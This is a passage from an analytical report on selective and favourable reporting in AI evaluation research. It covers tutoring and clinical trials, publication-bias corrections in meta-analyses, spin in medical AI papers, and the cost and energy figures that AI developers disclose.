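Researchers also choose how much use a pupil needs to count as a user. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that an Arizona district offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, a difference that the organisation behind the study equated to three extra months of learning. Half the pupils reached this threshold, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. Barshay warns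 that the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, and the study's sponsor hopes to fund a randomised trial.

Randomised trials can estimate the effect on users more credibly, because researchers can compare everyone offered the product with everyone not offered it and then adjust for how many used it. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed the requested 12 hours, and the adjusted effect for them was 0.380. But the adjustment assumes that the lessons had no effect on a pupil who did 11 hours. Such a pupil probably learned something, so 0.380 is likely too high. This problem is small compared with Holt's examples because the trial's rate of use was high, and the published headline was the average for all pupils.

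### Maryland

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned instructors to add the university's AI assistant to their course pages or to teach without it. Among sections of the same course, those where students had access had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

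The assistant itself is unlikely to have caused most of the drop in grades. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it for just one session. If the whole drop had come from the students who opened it, their grades would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take a typical student into the bottom 1%. Access could have affected the other students indirectly, for example if instructors taught differently, but the gap could also reflect chance differences between instructors, since there were only 15 in each group.

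Most classes also made little use of the assistant as a tutor. Only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term, and nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about AI that coaches students, as Khanmigo is designed to do.

Here, the selective emphasis makes AI look worse. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, reports the 0.37 drop in grades and adds that participation fell by a similar amount in the full sample. It omits the smaller drop in grades in the full sample, which another version of the abstract gives as 0.29, with a p-value below 0.10, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. Neither abstract mentions how few students used the assistant.

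The university had little commercial reason to exaggerate the harm. Its provost, a co-author, asked for the study before a planned release of the assistant to all 40,000 students. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the wider release is still on hold. The university commissioned a test that could stop the launch and published the unwelcome result, which is the opposite of selecting outcomes likely to look good. However, researchers also benefit from attention, and a striking result can attract it whether it shows benefit or harm.

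Another trial found the opposite effect at universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors raised learning by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers registered their analysis in advance and mostly used supervised paper exams. Such exams measure what students can do unaided better than course grades, which often include homework. The tools differed from those in the Maryland trial, so both results could be right. Anyone who knows of both trials but cites only one as the verdict on AI in universities is selecting evidence by its result.

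### AI Consult in Kenya

The best-known developer study in clinics has a similar gap between its headline and its final outcome. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health tested in Nairobi. The tool runs in the background while a clinician records a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The team, which included staff of both organisations, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool in 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records.

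Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When asked later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper reports both results, but its abstract leaves out the patients' responses and includes only the error reductions and the finding that every surveyed clinician with the tool thought it had improved the care they gave.

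The two results are compatible. Many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up whatever the clinician does, so preventing an error may change nothing they notice within days. It could still matter a great deal to the few with a serious illness, but a survey of how people feel would probably miss this. The reviewers also worked from written records, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the apparent improvement in care could be better note-keeping. The study is good evidence that the tool changed what clinicians recorded and prescribed, but it does not establish whether patients were healthier.

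### AI note-taking tools

Many clinics now use AI to listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. These tools could affect doctors' time, their wellbeing, the clinic's income and the bills that insurers pay, and improving one may worsen another.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use a tool from the company Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or neither. Nabla's tool reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with doctors who had no tool, which would save less than nine minutes a day for a doctor who writes notes for 90 minutes. The reduction with Microsoft's tool was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Burnout scores improved modestly with both tools. Nabla could therefore advertise either result, while Microsoft would benefit more from advertising the improvement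 in burnout.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, in which 66 clinicians began using a note-taking tool at different, randomly chosen times. Their burnout scores fell, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Doctors in both trials knew when they had the tool, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, doctors' exhaustion is worth measuring in its own right, and they are the best people to report it.

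Billing results are harder to interpret. American insurers generally pay more for a visit if the notes document a more complex problem, and AI may record details that a tired doctor would leave out. Suppose a tool costs a clinic $200 a month per doctor, each doctor sees 300 patients a month, and fuller notes allow the clinic to charge $40 more for 5% of visits. The clinic takes in an extra $600 a month per doctor, $400 more than the tool costs. The insurer pays that $600 and may pass it on through higher premiums. A vendor could call this a threefold return on the clinic's money, even if no patient received better care.

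Higher bills don't prove abuse, because doctors may have been leaving out work they did, in which case the insurer was underpaying before. To find out, auditors would have to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits. Trials that measure minutes and burnout can't show whether the higher bills are justified. An evaluation that counts the clinic's extra income as a benefit should also count the insurer's extra cost.

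### When an early result is enough

Developers can reply that final outcomes are often known too late to be useful. Google and Fab AI defend short trials this way, arguing that schools are deciding about AI now, with little evidence, and that a quick trial can help them while longer research continues. Gemini changed from version 2.5 to 3.0 during the nine weeks of lessons in their trial. By the end of a five-year study of pupils' exam results or patients' survival, the product being tested would no longer exist.

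Evaluators can reasonably use an intermediate outcome if other research has shown that improving it usually improves the final one, and if the product is unlikely to cause harm in another way. Correct prescriptions for pneumonia meet the first condition, because doctors already know that treatment saves lives. A reduction in prescribing errors would be valuable evidence even if a trial were too small to detect a change in deaths, provided that the evaluators also checked for unnecessary tests and drugs.

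Practice marks with an AI helper fail the first condition. Marks normally go up because a pupil has learned something, but an AI that supplies answers raises them without any learning, as the Turkish trial showed. Lack of time doesn't justify skipping an unaided exam, which takes an hour or two. The reply also doesn't justify a summary that omits a final outcome researchers have measured, such as how the Kenyan patients said they felt.

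Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee study does not yet include final results for its second primary outcome, the state's annual mathematics exam. They say in their paper that they will add the results for both years once these are final.

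## Missing studies and favourable wording in research on AI

Oreopoulos and Low have told readers which Tennessee result is still to come, so people will notice if it never appears. Most researchers don't do this, so outsiders may never hear of a study that found no benefit. But researchers who pool many studies can still look for the pattern that publication bias leaves in published results.

### How researchers infer missing studies

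Suppose many teams test the same AI tutor, which truly raises marks by 0.2 standard deviations, and journals publish only statistically significant gains. A trial with 800 pupils in each group will almost always detect the gain. A trial with 50 in each group has a standard error of 0.2, so it needs a result of at least 0.39 to reach significance, which only a few trials of that size will get by chance.

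| Pupils in each group | Standard error | Share of trials with a significant gain | Average result in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |

A *funnel plot* makes missing studies visible. Each study is a dot, with its result on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. If every study is published, the dots form an upside-down funnel, with precise studies clustered near the true effect at the top and small studies spread evenly to both sides below. If small studies with poor results are missing, the lower left of the funnel is empty.

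*Egger's test* measures the lopsidedness. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts each study's result from its standard error, giving more weight to precise studies. Without selection the line should be roughly flat, so a clear slope is a warning sign of selection. The line's prediction for an imaginary study with a standard error of zero is a corrected estimate, known as PET.

PET can overcorrect. With equal numbers of published trials of each size in the example, the weighted average is 0.23 and PET gives 0.11, about half the true effect. When the tutor works, selection hardly affects the largest trials, so the relationship between effect size and standard error is a curve. PEESE, which replaces the standard error with its square, gives 0.18. But if the tutor did nothing, PEESE would give 0.10, while PET would correctly give zero. Analysts therefore usually start with PET and move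 to PEESE only if PET finds an effect.

In *trim-and-fill*, the analyst removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side of the funnel plot until the rest look symmetrical, then finds the centre of those that remain. The analyst then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side, and recalculates the average.

*Model averaging* avoids relying on one correction. The analyst fits a set of models with different assumptions about whether AI has an effect and whether, and how, journals select results. Models that predict the data well get more weight in the average. Because several of the models fix the effect at exactly zero, the interval around the averaged estimate can begin at exactly zero.

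A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than missing studies. A tool's designers may help in the classroom during a small trial, while a large trial depends on busy teachers, so the effect may really be bigger in the small trial. Tests for this asymmetry can't distinguish a missing study from a missing outcome, since a researcher who measures six outcomes and publishes only the best one produces the same lopsided pattern. They also can't detect a bias that inflates large and small studies equally, such as a weak comparator.

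### Learning with AI

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), by František Bartoš and others, is the largest application of these methods to AI, pooling 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. It reports strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for this bias with model averaging reduces the average effect to 0.196 standard deviations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323). That is about a third of the uncorrected effect, which implies an uncorrected effect of roughly 0.6. The results were similar for studies published before and after 2023, so the problem predates the chatbot boom.

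Effects vary widely around the average. The effect in a new study would probably fall between −1.521 and 1.908. If effects are roughly normally distributed across that range, about four in ten would be negative. Few teaching methods shift results by one and a half standard deviations in either direction, so some of the spread probably comes from faulty studies and from mixing very different outcomes. Bartoš and colleagues, quoted in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, call a positive effect plausible but the existing evidence too poor to guide schools.

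*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*, has retracted one of the most cited papers in this literature. The paper, a meta-analysis of 51 studies published in May 2025 by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, a large effect, and learning perception and higher-order thinking by about 0.46. In *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), the education researcher Ben Williamson told 404 Media that readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month and that influential people had shared it as grounds for promoting AI in education.

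Six days after the paper came out, Bartoš and two co-authors posted a reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. They found that the effects shrank greatly after correction and that the evidence for a benefit disappeared. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) give the corrected estimate as 0.37 in *LLAMA LIMA*. An effect of that size would matter in a classroom if the estimate were reliable, so the reanalysis showed that the data couldn't settle whether ChatGPT helps.

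Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway found more basic faults, which Plagiarism Today summarises in *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Wang and Fan reported an effect of 0.867, but their own forest plot, a chart of each study's result beside the pooled one, implied an effect of about 0.5. They had also included a retracted study and several that they had mislabelled. Ilkka Tuomi, another critic, noticed that they had copied an earlier team's search terms, including the spelling mistakes.

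Humanities and Social Sciences Communications retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. In the *Retraction Note*, the editor gives "discrepancies in the meta‑analysis" as the reason, credits Ingebrigtsen and Lukic with raising them, and adds that Wang and Fan did not reply. The retraction was therefore based on errors in the analysis and does not settle whether there was publication bias. The clearest selection in this episode happened after publication, when two analyses of the same data were public within a week but the reanalysis got only a fraction of the attention.

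Correcting for missing studies would not have made the evidence reliable. Code Acts in Education describes work by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues, who re-examined the studies behind Wang and Fan's paper and another meta-analysis. In most of them, the students with ChatGPT and the students without it had not received comparable teaching. If a class with a chatbot also gets better exercises, reviewers will attribute the benefit of the exercises to the chatbot, however many studies they pool.

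### A narrower review finds little bias

Strohmaier and colleagues review only studies of mathematics and update their review every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and gives an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.72). Their model-averaged test gives a 27% probability of publication bias, down from 50% before considering the data. This is only weak evidence against bias, for which they use the technical term "anecdotal".

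Correction hardly changes the mathematics estimate, which becomes 0.50, but it widens the interval to between 0.00 and 0.72. The test gives a 96% probability that AI has some effect on mathematics learning and a 4% probability that it has none. That 4% is enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to zero.

The selection of studies may explain part of the contrast with Bartoš and colleagues. Strohmaier and colleagues drop studies with implausible data or references that don't exist, unless the researchers can explain them. In the latest update they removed a study that used data from another team's paper without acknowledgement. Small studies with implausibly large effects make a funnel plot lopsided, so removing them also removes some of the apparent bias. But the review also excludes theses and unpublished reports, where disappointing results might well end up.

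Even within mathematics, the average effect is a poor guide to how well a particular product works. The estimated effect was 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 where it replaced the teacher. It was 0.35 in studies that randomly assigned individual students and 0.54 in studies without random assignment, although the evidence that study design affects the result is inconclusive. A company selling a tutor to replace lessons could mislead a school by quoting the average of 0.52, even though the figure is accurate.

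### Programming and office work

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025 and found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations (0.09 to 0.58). Egger's test showed far more asymmetry than chance would produce. However, the trim-and-fill method added no missing studies, and Maier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from real differences between settings.

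Their other results support this. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the gains in companies and open-source projects do not differ clearly from zero. Laboratory experiments tend to be small, while a study of open-source work can cover thousands of code repositories. The funnel plot would therefore lean to one side even if researchers had published every study.

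But trim-and-fill is less reliable when results vary this much, because it assumes that the complete set of studies would be symmetrical around one average. Studies with a lower risk of bias also found a smaller gain, 0.08 compared with 0.50 for the rest, although chance could explain the difference. The pooled estimate of 0.33 may therefore be too high even if no study is missing. It is also weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026, which are far more capable than the tools in these studies.

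The same review found no clear effect on how much students learn about programming (0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47). Results depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam. In three of the ten studies the AI group could use it, so those studies measured performance with AI, which the Turkish school trial showed can differ sharply from learning.

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, looked at a wider range of work, including customer support, advertising and legal analysis. Their preferred estimate is that AI raises productivity on a task by about 17%, and they conclude that publication bias is not a major factor. However, their funnel plot is lopsided, and their conclusion depends on the choice of correction. PET reduces the estimate from 16.7% to 7.4%, while PEESE leaves it at 16.7%.

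Coupé and Wu followed the usual rule of moving on to PEESE because the PET estimate differed from zero. Yet the PET slope was large and highly significant, and PET's straight line fitted the data better on the statistic they used to choose between ways of weighting the studies. A range of 7% to 17% would describe the evidence of early 2025 more fairly than 17% alone.

Twenty of the 45 studies that Coupé and Wu reviewed gave a percentage gain in the abstract, and those gains averaged about 33%. Across all 1,161 estimates that Coupé and Wu could convert to percentages, the mean was 26% and the median 15%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of studies are not identical, but it suggests that researchers tend to put their larger numbers in the abstract, where most people will read them. The choice of outcome may also affect the size of the reported gain. Measures of quantity, such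 as speed, rose by 22.5% and measures of quality by 8.0%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

| Field | Evidence pooled | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, all subjects | 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses | About 0.6 standard deviations | 0.20 |
| Learning mathematics | 74 results from 37 studies | 0.52 standard deviations | 0.50 |
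| Programmers' productivity | 16 results from 14 studies | 0.33 standard deviations | 0.33 (trim-and-fill) |
| Productivity on work tasks | 1,161 results from 41 studies | 16.7% | 7.4% (PET) or 16.7% (PEESE) |

### Why the fields seem to differ

The reviews differ more in their conclusions than in their evidence. Maier and colleagues found asymmetric funnel plots, as did Coupé and Wu, but both teams gave reasons to discount the asymmetry. Of the reviews that report little bias, only the one on mathematics relies on a test that favours a finding of no bias from the start. The amount of evidence also matters, because a pattern that stands out among 1,840 results can easily be missed among 37 studies.

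Some of the difference is probably real. A lecturer can cheaply run a small study by giving one class ChatGPT, teaching another as usual and comparing their marks a few weeks later. When a field has many such studies, journals have more to choose from, and a researcher loses little by abandoning one. Productivity experiments often require paid professionals or an employer's cooperation, and a team that has spent a year arranging one has good reason to publish whatever it finds.

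Eight of the 14 productivity studies in Maier and colleagues' review were preprints, which do not need a journal's approval, while all ten learning studies had passed peer review. If journals favour significant results, that preference would distort the learning studies more. Productivity research could still be missing results from companies that run experiments on their own staff and do not publish them.

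Statistical tests can't distinguish between these explanations. A better check would be to list the AI trials that researchers registered in advance and see which ones they published, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants.

### Favourable wording in medical research

Published studies can still contain spin. In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan examined 423 medical AI studies from 2023. They defined spin as distorting findings so that a tool's performance seems more beneficial than it is. The two broad kinds they counted were overemphasising the results and exaggerating how ready a tool is for clinical use.

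| Feature | Share of the 423 studies |
|---|---|
| Strong statements in the main text, such as "clearly shows" | 71% |
| Conclusions in the abstract that focus selectively on significant results | 56% |
| Qualifiers in the abstract, such as "might" or "very", that subtly suggest stronger findings | 48% |
| Recommendations for clinical practice without external validation in the same study | 24% |
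| Leading words in the title | 9% |

Of these features, the 56% is the closest to selective outcome reporting, because a doctor who reads only the abstract will miss the results that were not significant. The 24% is worrying because a model can do well in one hospital and badly in the next. External validation checks for this by testing the model on patients from somewhere other than where its developers built it. The phrases "clearly shows" and "might" are less serious, because the first is fair when a result is clear and the second usually weakens a claim.

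Judging wording is subjective, and a single reviewer did most of the coding. A second reviewer repeated the work only where the first was unsure, so the study doesn't measure how often two reviewers would agree across the whole sample. Yuan and Tan also had no comparison group of medical studies without AI. Their figures are good evidence that favourable wording is common in medical AI research, but not that it is more common there than in the rest of medicine.

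### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Funnel plots and counts of wording depend on published work. Outsiders mostly rely on people who worked at a company to learn what it decided not to publish. In December 2025, Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported, citing four anonymous people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on ways AI could harm the economy. The four said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team.

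One of the two was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. Wired's sources said his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Cunningham declined to comment. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an internal memo obtained by Wired that the company should still discuss hard subjects but, because it was putting AI into the world, should also "build the solutions".

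Earlier events make the account more believable but don't prove it. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in 2024 and complained publicly about limits on publishing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he blamed the many angles from which the company reviewed its output. Fortune (2024) reported that the economic researchers in his group then moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Wired report, Chatterji reports to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for damage control.

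That reporting line gives the company a motive and an opportunity to filter results. This matters for the evidence on productivity because the same team produced the claim that ChatGPT Enterprise users save 40 to 60 minutes a day. But the reporting line doesn't prove that anyone suppressed a finding, and the four sources may agree because they share a grievance or heard the same story from one another.

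The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. If managers ask economists to spend more time on solutions, the team may publish less about harm even if nobody rejects a paper. Whether that counts as selective reporting depends on why the managers asked. OpenAI has also published unwelcome numbers, including the analysis that cut GPT-5's hundredfold speed-up to 1.39 times or less. One of its economists was still presenting research on jobs in April 2026, in the talk *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*. The evidence of selection would be stronger if the company had held back an unfavourable result while releasing a favourable one of similar quality.

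### Selection in negative claims

Critics of AI can also choose their evidence, for example by testing an old model and concluding that AI can't do the job. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how far academic papers lag behind the technology. They identified 18,574 papers published since 2022 that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For the 12,668 with enough information, they used an index that combines many benchmark scores to compare the most capable model tested with the best one publicly available at the time.

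The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one, and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. The gap is substantial, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on the same scale. Its exact size is uncertain because most papers don't disclose when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

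Many researchers generalise from the results of old models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a whole instead of the model tested. A finding that GPT-4o mini makes poor diagnoses can therefore lead readers to believe that AI in general does, long after better models have come out.

If critics were selecting outdated models to support their case, papers with negative conclusions should use more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor registered that prediction in advance, and the data did not support it. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available, a difference that chance could easily produce (interval −0.79 to 0.20). Slow publishing and the cost of the best models could lead both enthusiasts and sceptics to use outdated ones. The test covers only the choice of model, so sceptics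 could still be picking hard tasks or poor prompts.

Weak research on AI's effects on people can also spread quickly, whether or not its findings favour AI. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* describes a study of 1,923 adults that the American Psychological Association promoted in a press release and *Time* covered. The journal is now investigating the study after critics questioned its design, analysis and ethics approval. One critic noticed that the bars in a chart did not match their labels. The investigation does not establish that the study is flawed, and mistakes of this kind would be evidence of poor quality rather than selective reporting.

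The widely repeated claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail is an example of selective reporting. It comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at MIT, which drew on interviews at about 50 organisations, a survey of about 150 managers and public accounts of some 300 AI projects. By the report's count, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that did run one succeeded.

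The same report gave much better results for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 50% of organisations had piloted and 40% had put into use, a success rate of four in five. The emphasis on the 95% figure came from the report's own summary, not from journalists, but a writer who quotes only that figure is still selecting the less favourable result. Both sets of figures come from a small sample that may not represent companies in general.

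## Costs missing from developers' accounts

The 95% failure rate depended on counting organisations that had never run a pilot, and accounts of what AI costs also depend on what their authors count. An account's *boundary* separates the effects its author attributes to a system from those left out. A figure can be true within its boundary and still mislead if the author counts a wide range of benefits but only a narrow range of costs.

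Suppose a company sells AI software that plans routes for delivery vans. It announces that its customers' vans emitted 10,000 tonnes less carbon dioxide last year, while the servers running the software emitted 50 tonnes, a ratio of 200 to 1. But most customers would otherwise have used ordinary route-planning software, so the AI accounts for only 2,000 tonnes of the saving. Building the servers and training the model emitted another 450 tonnes. Cheaper deliveries also led customers to make extra trips, which added 500 tonnes. The ratio of savings to emissions is therefore 2 to 1, and the net saving is 1,000 tonnes, about a tenth of what the announcement implied.

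What an account should include depends on the question it answers. Training matters when the question is whether the software was worth building, but a customer deciding whether to plan one more route can ignore it, because the company has already trained the model. In either case, the account should use the same scope for costs and benefits, so if it credits the software with the fuel customers save, it should also include the extra trips they make.

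### What developers disclose at release

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on missing costs. It scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers reported on both their own and other companies' models.

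The team scored reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' reports 2.64.

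The 0.77 figure seems too high for the release reports alone. The study's quarterly averages work out to 0.56 across the 186 models, so the higher figure may include developers' later reports. Part of the gap between developers and third parties comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for third-party work on each subject, so a paper on bias usually entered the sample because it had tested for bias. A developer's release report entered the sample whatever it covered, and scored zero on every subject it left out. The comparison is good evidence that detailed results mostly come from third parties, but a typical third party doesn't cover all seven subjects.

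Weighting the quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly scores for release reports:

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

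Reuel and colleagues report that environmental disclosure fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. The largest fall in these averages came earlier, between 2022 and 2023, and another followed in 2025. New developers may account for some of the decline, since the number of models more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. But the team also found that individual companies were reporting less. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

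Labour is the least reported subject. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned it, and third parties added almost nothing because they rarely have access to the information.

Developers sometimes publish information elsewhere that their release reports leave out. Release reports from the French company Mistral scored an average of zero on environmental costs, but in 2025 the company published an assessment of one model's emissions and water use, carried out with the French environmental agency.

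### Choosing silence and lacking a method

Developers may leave out a cost because the result would look bad or because nobody knows how to measure it. To find out which, researchers interviewed 10 people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025.

The evidence that developers deliberately stay silent is strongest for environmental costs. Developers used to publish these costs, so they are able to measure them. One interviewee from a for-profit developer called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. If these descriptions are accurate, the omission is selective outcome reporting in the wider sense.

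Developers may also omit energy figures because these can give rivals an idea of how much computing a model needed. Those who rent their computers may be unable to calculate emissions, because these depend on the local grid and, as one interviewee complained, some providers won't reveal even a data centre's postal code.

Lack of a method better explains gaps on privacy and some kinds of bias. Interviewees said that bias depends heavily on context and that designing new evaluations takes a lot of time. But one also said their company downplays bias because of the political climate, so both explanations can apply to the same gap.

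Reuel and colleagues attribute missing labour data mainly to the lack of reliable methods. This explanation is reasonable for the psychological effects of moderating violent material, which are hard to measure, but less convincing for the number of workers, the countries they live in and their pay. A developer could get this information from payroll records or from the contractor that hired the workers.

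Developers report most consistently on sensitive content, which interviewees linked to business customers' fear of embarrassment. Evidence that a model rarely produces abusive content helps sell it, whereas a figure for moderators' pay is unlikely to.

Ten interviews are too few to establish how common each motive is, and few people outside Europe and North America took part. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the evaluation, so a full description of a poor test can score 3. The team didn't score benefit claims in the same reports, so the study can't show that developers describe benefits more fully than costs.

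### The energy used by one Gemini prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of a chatbot's energy use from a large developer. The researchers work for Google and measured the machines that run its Gemini assistant. They report that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. They compare the electricity to less than nine seconds of television and the water to five drops.

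| | Counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | AI chips, the computers that host them, idle machines kept in reserve, cooling and other overheads | Training, data storage, outside networks, users' devices |
| Emissions | Electricity, after credit for clean-energy purchases; manufacture of the hardware | Grid emissions before that credit |
| Water | Water that evaporates in cooling data centres | Water used to generate the electricity |
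| Volume | A typical text prompt | Images and video; the total number of prompts |

Elsworth and colleagues published two estimates of the energy Google uses per prompt and used the higher one as their headline figure. The lower estimate, 0.10 watt-hours, counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, an approach similar to that of earlier benchmarks. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 without saying what it included.

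It is also defensible to leave training out of a figure for the impact of one more prompt, but an account of Gemini's total effect on the climate would need to include it.

The emissions figure depends more on the accounting method. *Location-based* accounting uses the average emissions of the grids that supply a company's power. *Market-based* accounting gives the company credit for the clean electricity it contracts to buy. Google's market-based rate for 2024 was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, and its location-based rate was 345. At the lower rate, 0.24 watt-hours produces 0.023 grams, and manufacturing the hardware adds 0.010. At the higher rate, the total is about 0.09 grams, almost three times the published figure. Google discloses both rates, so readers can calculate the higher total, but its headline figure uses only the lower rate.

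Google said the water Gemini uses per text prompt is orders of magnitude lower than earlier estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres. The 50-millilitre estimate comes from a study of an older model, GPT-3, by Shaolei Ren and others. Google's own review of earlier work gives that study's range as 10 to 50 millilitres. According to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*, Ren objected that Google had compared its on-site water use with his highest total, which also included indirect use. Newer models and machines probably use less water, but this comparison can't show how much less.

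### A median that says little about the total

Google's median energy per prompt is one model's average, not the middle value among individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model that serves Gemini, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that handles the prompt halfway along. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, also notes that Google's paper never precisely defines a prompt.

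Suppose an assistant uses three models. The small one needs 0.2 watt-hours per prompt, the medium one 1 and the large one 5. If they handle 45%, 45% and 10% of prompts, the median by Google's method is 1 watt-hour and the mean is 1.04. A year later, the small model handles 55% of prompts and the medium one 35%. The median has fallen fivefold, to 0.2, but the mean has fallen only 8%, to 0.96. The electricity bill depends on the mean and the number of prompts.

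Google reports that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and attributes most of this to better models. It doesn't publish average energy per prompt, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the mean fell. Google says it chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. That is a good reason if the aim is to tell users how much energy a typical prompt takes, but the demanding prompts also add to the system's total energy use.

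A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the roughly 12 terawatt-hours by which Google's energy use rose in 2025. A person can reasonably stop worrying about the energy used by asking Gemini a few questions. But most of the new demand must come from sources the per-prompt figure doesn't cover, such as training, video, heavier prompts, cloud customers or services unrelated to AI.

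Google had not replaced the figure by the summer of 2026. A Google sustainability page that refers to its 2026 Environmental Report still uses the comparison from May 2025, and Google says there that the estimates have not been independently verified.

### Google's totals for 2025

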